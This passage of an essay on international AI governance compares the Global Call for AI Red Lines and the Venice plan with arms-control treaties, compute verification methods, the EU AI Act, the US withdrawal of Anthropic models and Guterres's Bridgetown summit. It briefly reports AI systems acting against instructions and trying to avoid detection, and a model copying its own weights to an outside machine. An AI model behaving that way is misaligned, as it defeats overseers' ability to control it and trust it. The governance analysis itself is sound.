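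Two months after Shanghai, some of the same people asked for much more by signing the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) counted more than 200 initial signers, including Hinton and Mary Robinson. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists Adam Gleave, Tang Jie and Isabella Duan, who had all signed in Venice.

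Unlike the Venice statement, the Global Call attached a date to enforcement, which suggests that at least some of the Venice signatories no longer thought a convening body was enough, if they ever had. This inference is uncertain because different people wrote the two texts, and people sign open letters they would have worded differently. The Beijing statement of March 2024 had also been blunter than the Venice one, so the demands have not hardened steadily.

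The Global Call was less precise about what to enforce. It suggested red lines, such as bans on autonomous replication and on AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments.

As of 5 December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement. Semafor doubted from the start that the United States and China would slow down to adopt red lines. After Trump's speeches this September and November, an enforceable agreement that includes the United States is close to impossible by 31 December. This gives the Venice signatories some support for asking for less at first, though it doesn't show that governments would have accepted the lighter version.

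## How the arguments fare against past treaties and the record since 2024

Asking governments for less at first makes sense only if a body with few powers can achieve something. Arms control offers good evidence on this, because rivals there had to restrain technology that also has peaceful uses. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five such arrangements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of sensitive goods. None of the five allows an international body to impose sanctions on its own.

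### Bodies that inspect but cannot punish

The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. If they find a breach, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action. Each state then applies the sanctions under its own law.

An opposition group, rather than the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA's reports showed Iran keeping to the deal even after the United States left it in 2018, until renewed American sanctions began to take effect. So an agency that couldn't impose penalties could still establish who was complying, but it couldn't make the United States keep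 to the deal.

When punishment came, it was severe, and individual states carried it out. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared Iran in breach again. Israel attacked the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites that month, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger rights of inspection. Any of its 193 members can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which can begin within 12 hours of notice. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop the inspection. Each member must also set up a National Authority to apply the treaty at home, much as the Venice signatories wanted for AI.

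Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to admit foreign inspectors at very short notice. This is strong evidence that sovereignty does not rule out intrusive checks. But in the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested one of these short-notice "challenge inspections". The routine work went better, and by July 2023 members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

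Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 but defied it by continuing to use chemical weapons and obstructing investigators. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's vetoes protected Syria in the Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also have vetoes there.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members pass national laws and report each year on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. A support office of three full-time staff assists them. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a weapons programme, Biopreparat, that employed over 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned how big it was from two defectors, in 1989 and 1992.

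Negotiators later tried to add verification, but the United States rejected the result in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons: concern about proprietary information, and the risk that a violator could still hide work at sites it did not have to declare. A plan to inspect data centres would probably face the same two objections.

The Venice body's powers are closer to those of the Biological Weapons Convention than to those of the IAEA, because it couldn't send inspectors. That is a more serious gap than the one some critics complain about, its inability to punish anyone, which the IAEA shares.

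Wasil and colleagues concluded that verification is essential, though five cases can't prove this. States choose which inspections to accept, as Downs and colleagues would point out, and the Soviet Union might never have joined a biological weapons treaty that included inspections. Inspectors might also have missed Biopreparat. But after defectors described the program, an inspectorate would have given other states a way to check their claims.

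The START treaties had no international inspectorate. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's sites, and under the original treaty some monitored certain facilities around the clock, checking every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus. This worked until relations collapsed over Ukraine. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so, and the last treaty expired in February 2026.

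Decisions by consensus have caused trouble elsewhere too. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control group, agree by consensus on lists of sensitive goods, and each decides how to apply them. Russia has obstructed updates to the lists, and the group has no procedure for expelling it, so other members have had to write their own controls outside the arrangement. If the Venice coordinating body worked by consensus, one government could block a new early-warning threshold. AI thresholds would also need revising far more often than a list of lasers and radio equipment.

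### What outsiders could check

Several of the same researchers contributed to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which describes ten ways to detect two kinds of breach: training runs that break agreed limits, and data centres that are too large or have forbidden equipment. An agreement could measure a training run by the number of computations it takes. The largest runs in 2024 took about 10²⁵.

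| Method | What it could detect | What the state must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Large data centres and chip factories, from their appearance and heat | Nothing |
| Energy monitoring | Sites drawing enough power for a large cluster, and roughly how much computing they do | Nothing, or grid data if it agrees to meters |
| Customs data | Imports of AI chips beyond what declared sites need | Trade records, often held by the exporter |
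| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware | Bank reports |
| Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites and training runs | Whatever insiders choose to tell |
| Data-centre inspections | The size of a site and the chips in it | Physical access |
| Chip-factory inspections | How many chips a plant makes, and whether they follow design rules | Access to the plant and its output |
| Developer inspections | How a company trained its models | Staff interviews, documents and possibly code |
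| Chip location tracking | Where advanced chips are | The location of each chip |
| Chip-based reporting | Use of chips for a forbidden purpose | Automatic alerts about what the chips are doing |

States can use the first five methods without the suspected country's permission, so these raise few sovereignty problems. The IAEA already compares satellite images with what governments tell it about their nuclear sites. But a heat signature shows only that a building is full of computers, not whether they are training a dangerous model or running a video service. Energy figures are also coarse and may reveal only large violations.

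Closer inspection requires consent. Even inspectors inside a data centre would probably need chips that keep activity logs to find out whether a forbidden training run had taken place there, and the states where the chips are made would first have to agree on such logs.

Most of these methods measure computing, but the Venice signatories also wanted to check test results and the safeguards in a safety case. Only a visit to the developer comes close to doing that. Even an honest test result might not show that a model is safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports Bengio telling a Security Council meeting that September that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection.

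Later work has clarified the options for verification, but they are not yet ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, found that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, though many of the technologies still had to be built and tested. The layers combined security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could show which country its chips were operating in, but customers would choose whether to install it.

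At the same Security Council meeting in 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, was still proposing that states build evaluation and verification systems. For now, governments can probably locate a rival's biggest data centres, but they can't reliably confirm what is running inside. The enforcement objection is therefore strong on verification, though it is partly an objection to the current state of the technology. Wasil and colleagues thought a government's willingness to accept invasive checks would depend partly on how worried it was about AI, and that worry could change faster than the hardware.

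### What states have accepted

The European Union has gone furthest in making duties like those in the Venice statement compulsory. Its AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world who put general-purpose models on the EU market. Developers whose models pass a computing threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Developers who sign it promise to write a risk framework and submit a report on each model before release. They must also report a serious security breach within five days, including one where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to an outside machine. In the example of country A's self-copying model, this would cover an actual escape, but not necessarily the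 worrying test result that came before it.

Meta refused to sign the code, but the EU AI Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and order a model off the EU market. The 27 member states have accepted a common enforcer, so sovereignty is not an absolute barrier. But they had already been pooling power in this way for decades, none of them leads in AI development, and the act exempts military AI.

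China already requires companies to register generative AI services offered to the public, though its checks concentrate on content. In February 2025, a revised national emergency plan included AI among the risks for officials to monitor, and in April Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems. These steps are close to what the Venice signatories wanted each state to prepare at home, but China and the United States have no shared plan for an AI emergency.

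International arrangements are much looser. The network of AI safety institutes has run joint tests of models since its launch in November 2024, but it can't give orders to governments or developers, and China is not a member. Its current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests technical work more than emergency response.

The UN has created a scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, to give governments shared evidence, and a Global Dialogue where they can discuss it. At the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). Neither body can bind a state, but they have brought in many governments that the summits left out. Guterres later said that 111 of the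 participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

Some leaders have moved closer to the Venice plan. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This is almost the coordinating body in the Venice plan, with a meeting as the response to a crossed tripwire, but the leaders did not mention penalties. Germany, Canada and Singapore signed, but the United States and China did not.

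The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 also brought in companies. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers also promise ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. The Venice signatories had described automatic shutdown only for released models, so the companies promised more on this point than the scientists had asked for.

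Signatories of the Paris text also "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents and about "precursor signals of serious harm", which should include some near misses. But they agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion over when to do so.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Paris Call lacked enforcement power, and noted that it set no shared risk limits. LawZero, Bengio's own safety organisation, supported it anyway. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The Dutch list includes Britain, which refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025. The United States, China, Google and Meta did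 not sign, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussion.

| Venice duty | Closest equivalent in December 2026 | Binding or voluntary | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | Notification under the EU AI Act; registration of public AI services in China | Binding | EU-wide; national in China |
| Disclosure | Technical documentation under the AI Act; Paris Call promise to disclose capabilities and known risks | Binding in the EU; otherwise voluntary | EU-wide; international |
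| Incident reporting | Serious-incident reports under the AI Act; information-sharing under the Paris Call | Binding in the EU; otherwise voluntary | EU-wide; international |
| Tripwires | None between states; the September call proposes meetings at thresholds | Proposal only | International |
| Contingency plans | China's emergency plan; no joint plan with its rivals | Binding on Chinese officials | National |
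| Safety case | Risk framework and model report under the EU Code | Voluntary way to meet binding law | EU-wide |
| Audits | Outside evaluation under the EU Code and the Paris Call | Voluntary | EU-wide; international |
| Monitoring after release | Continuing risk assessment under the AI Act | Binding | EU-wide |
| Coordinating body | Network of institutes; UN panel and Global Dialogue | Voluntary | International |

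Outside the EU, nothing in the table creates obligations between states. That fits the signatories' expectation that domestic authorities would do most of the enforcement, but the coordination the signatories wanted between those authorities has hardly begun. At the September Security Council meeting, Bengio was still asking for a common definition of an AI incident, two years after the Venice statement used the term without defining it.

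### How Washington made Anthropic withdraw two models

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a "voluntary" system for overseeing frontier models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order requires national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model falls under the framework. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the government could see such models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

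Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A government that rejects global regulation of AI used a power it already had to take a leading company's best products off the market for almost three weeks. This shows that states can compel frontier developers, and that doing so need not take years of negotiation. If the Venice plan came into force, an American authority could act just as fast on a failed safety case.

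In June, unlike in that plan, the United States acted alone and under no standard that other countries had agreed to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and voiced a suspicion that the real motive was a feud with Anthropic over military use of its models. That suspicion is hard to test because the government had published no threshold for judging its decision. Anthropic itself had argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases.

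The framework that followed has not cleared this up. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to make it public. A foreign government that can't read the rules behind American decisions can't recognise those decisions as equivalent to its own, which is the kind of recognition the Venice signatories hoped for.

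The episode also complicates the worry about sovereignty. Foreign users lost access to a model because of a decision in Washington that their governments had no vote on. An international body with published thresholds and a right of reply might have intruded on those countries less than the United States did. Export controls restrict who receives a technology, so they don't obviously help with a model that an American company is still training for its own use.

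### What Guterres asked for in Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes Guterres asking states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "independent and credible oversight". The UN's own news report, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reports that he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one. He spoke more than once that day and may well have said both, but developing a framework within a year is a much bigger request than beginning talks about one.

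Guterres's framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't afford to do these things alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Most of this is in the Venice statement.

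He proposed very little on enforcement. There is no mention in the reports of penalties for states, a right to enter a data centre or a power to halt a training run. He didn't say whether "independent oversight" would mean an inspectorate or a committee that writes an annual report.

According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council the next day that AI companies should be held to account as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are. He also wanted common methods to verify risks. But the "legally binding instrument" he called for was on lethal autonomous weapons, not frontier models.

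Other speakers in Bridgetown were more willing to discuss compulsion. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said in a video message that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. The Venice signatories give the same example of a penalty. By Macron's count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had already signed the call.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of buying them. She also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Such terms would need no global enforcer and would leave control with Barbados, but a small country may lack the bargaining power to get them.

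Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to persuade states to write the framework and decide what its oversight can do. States had not chosen his successor when he spoke.
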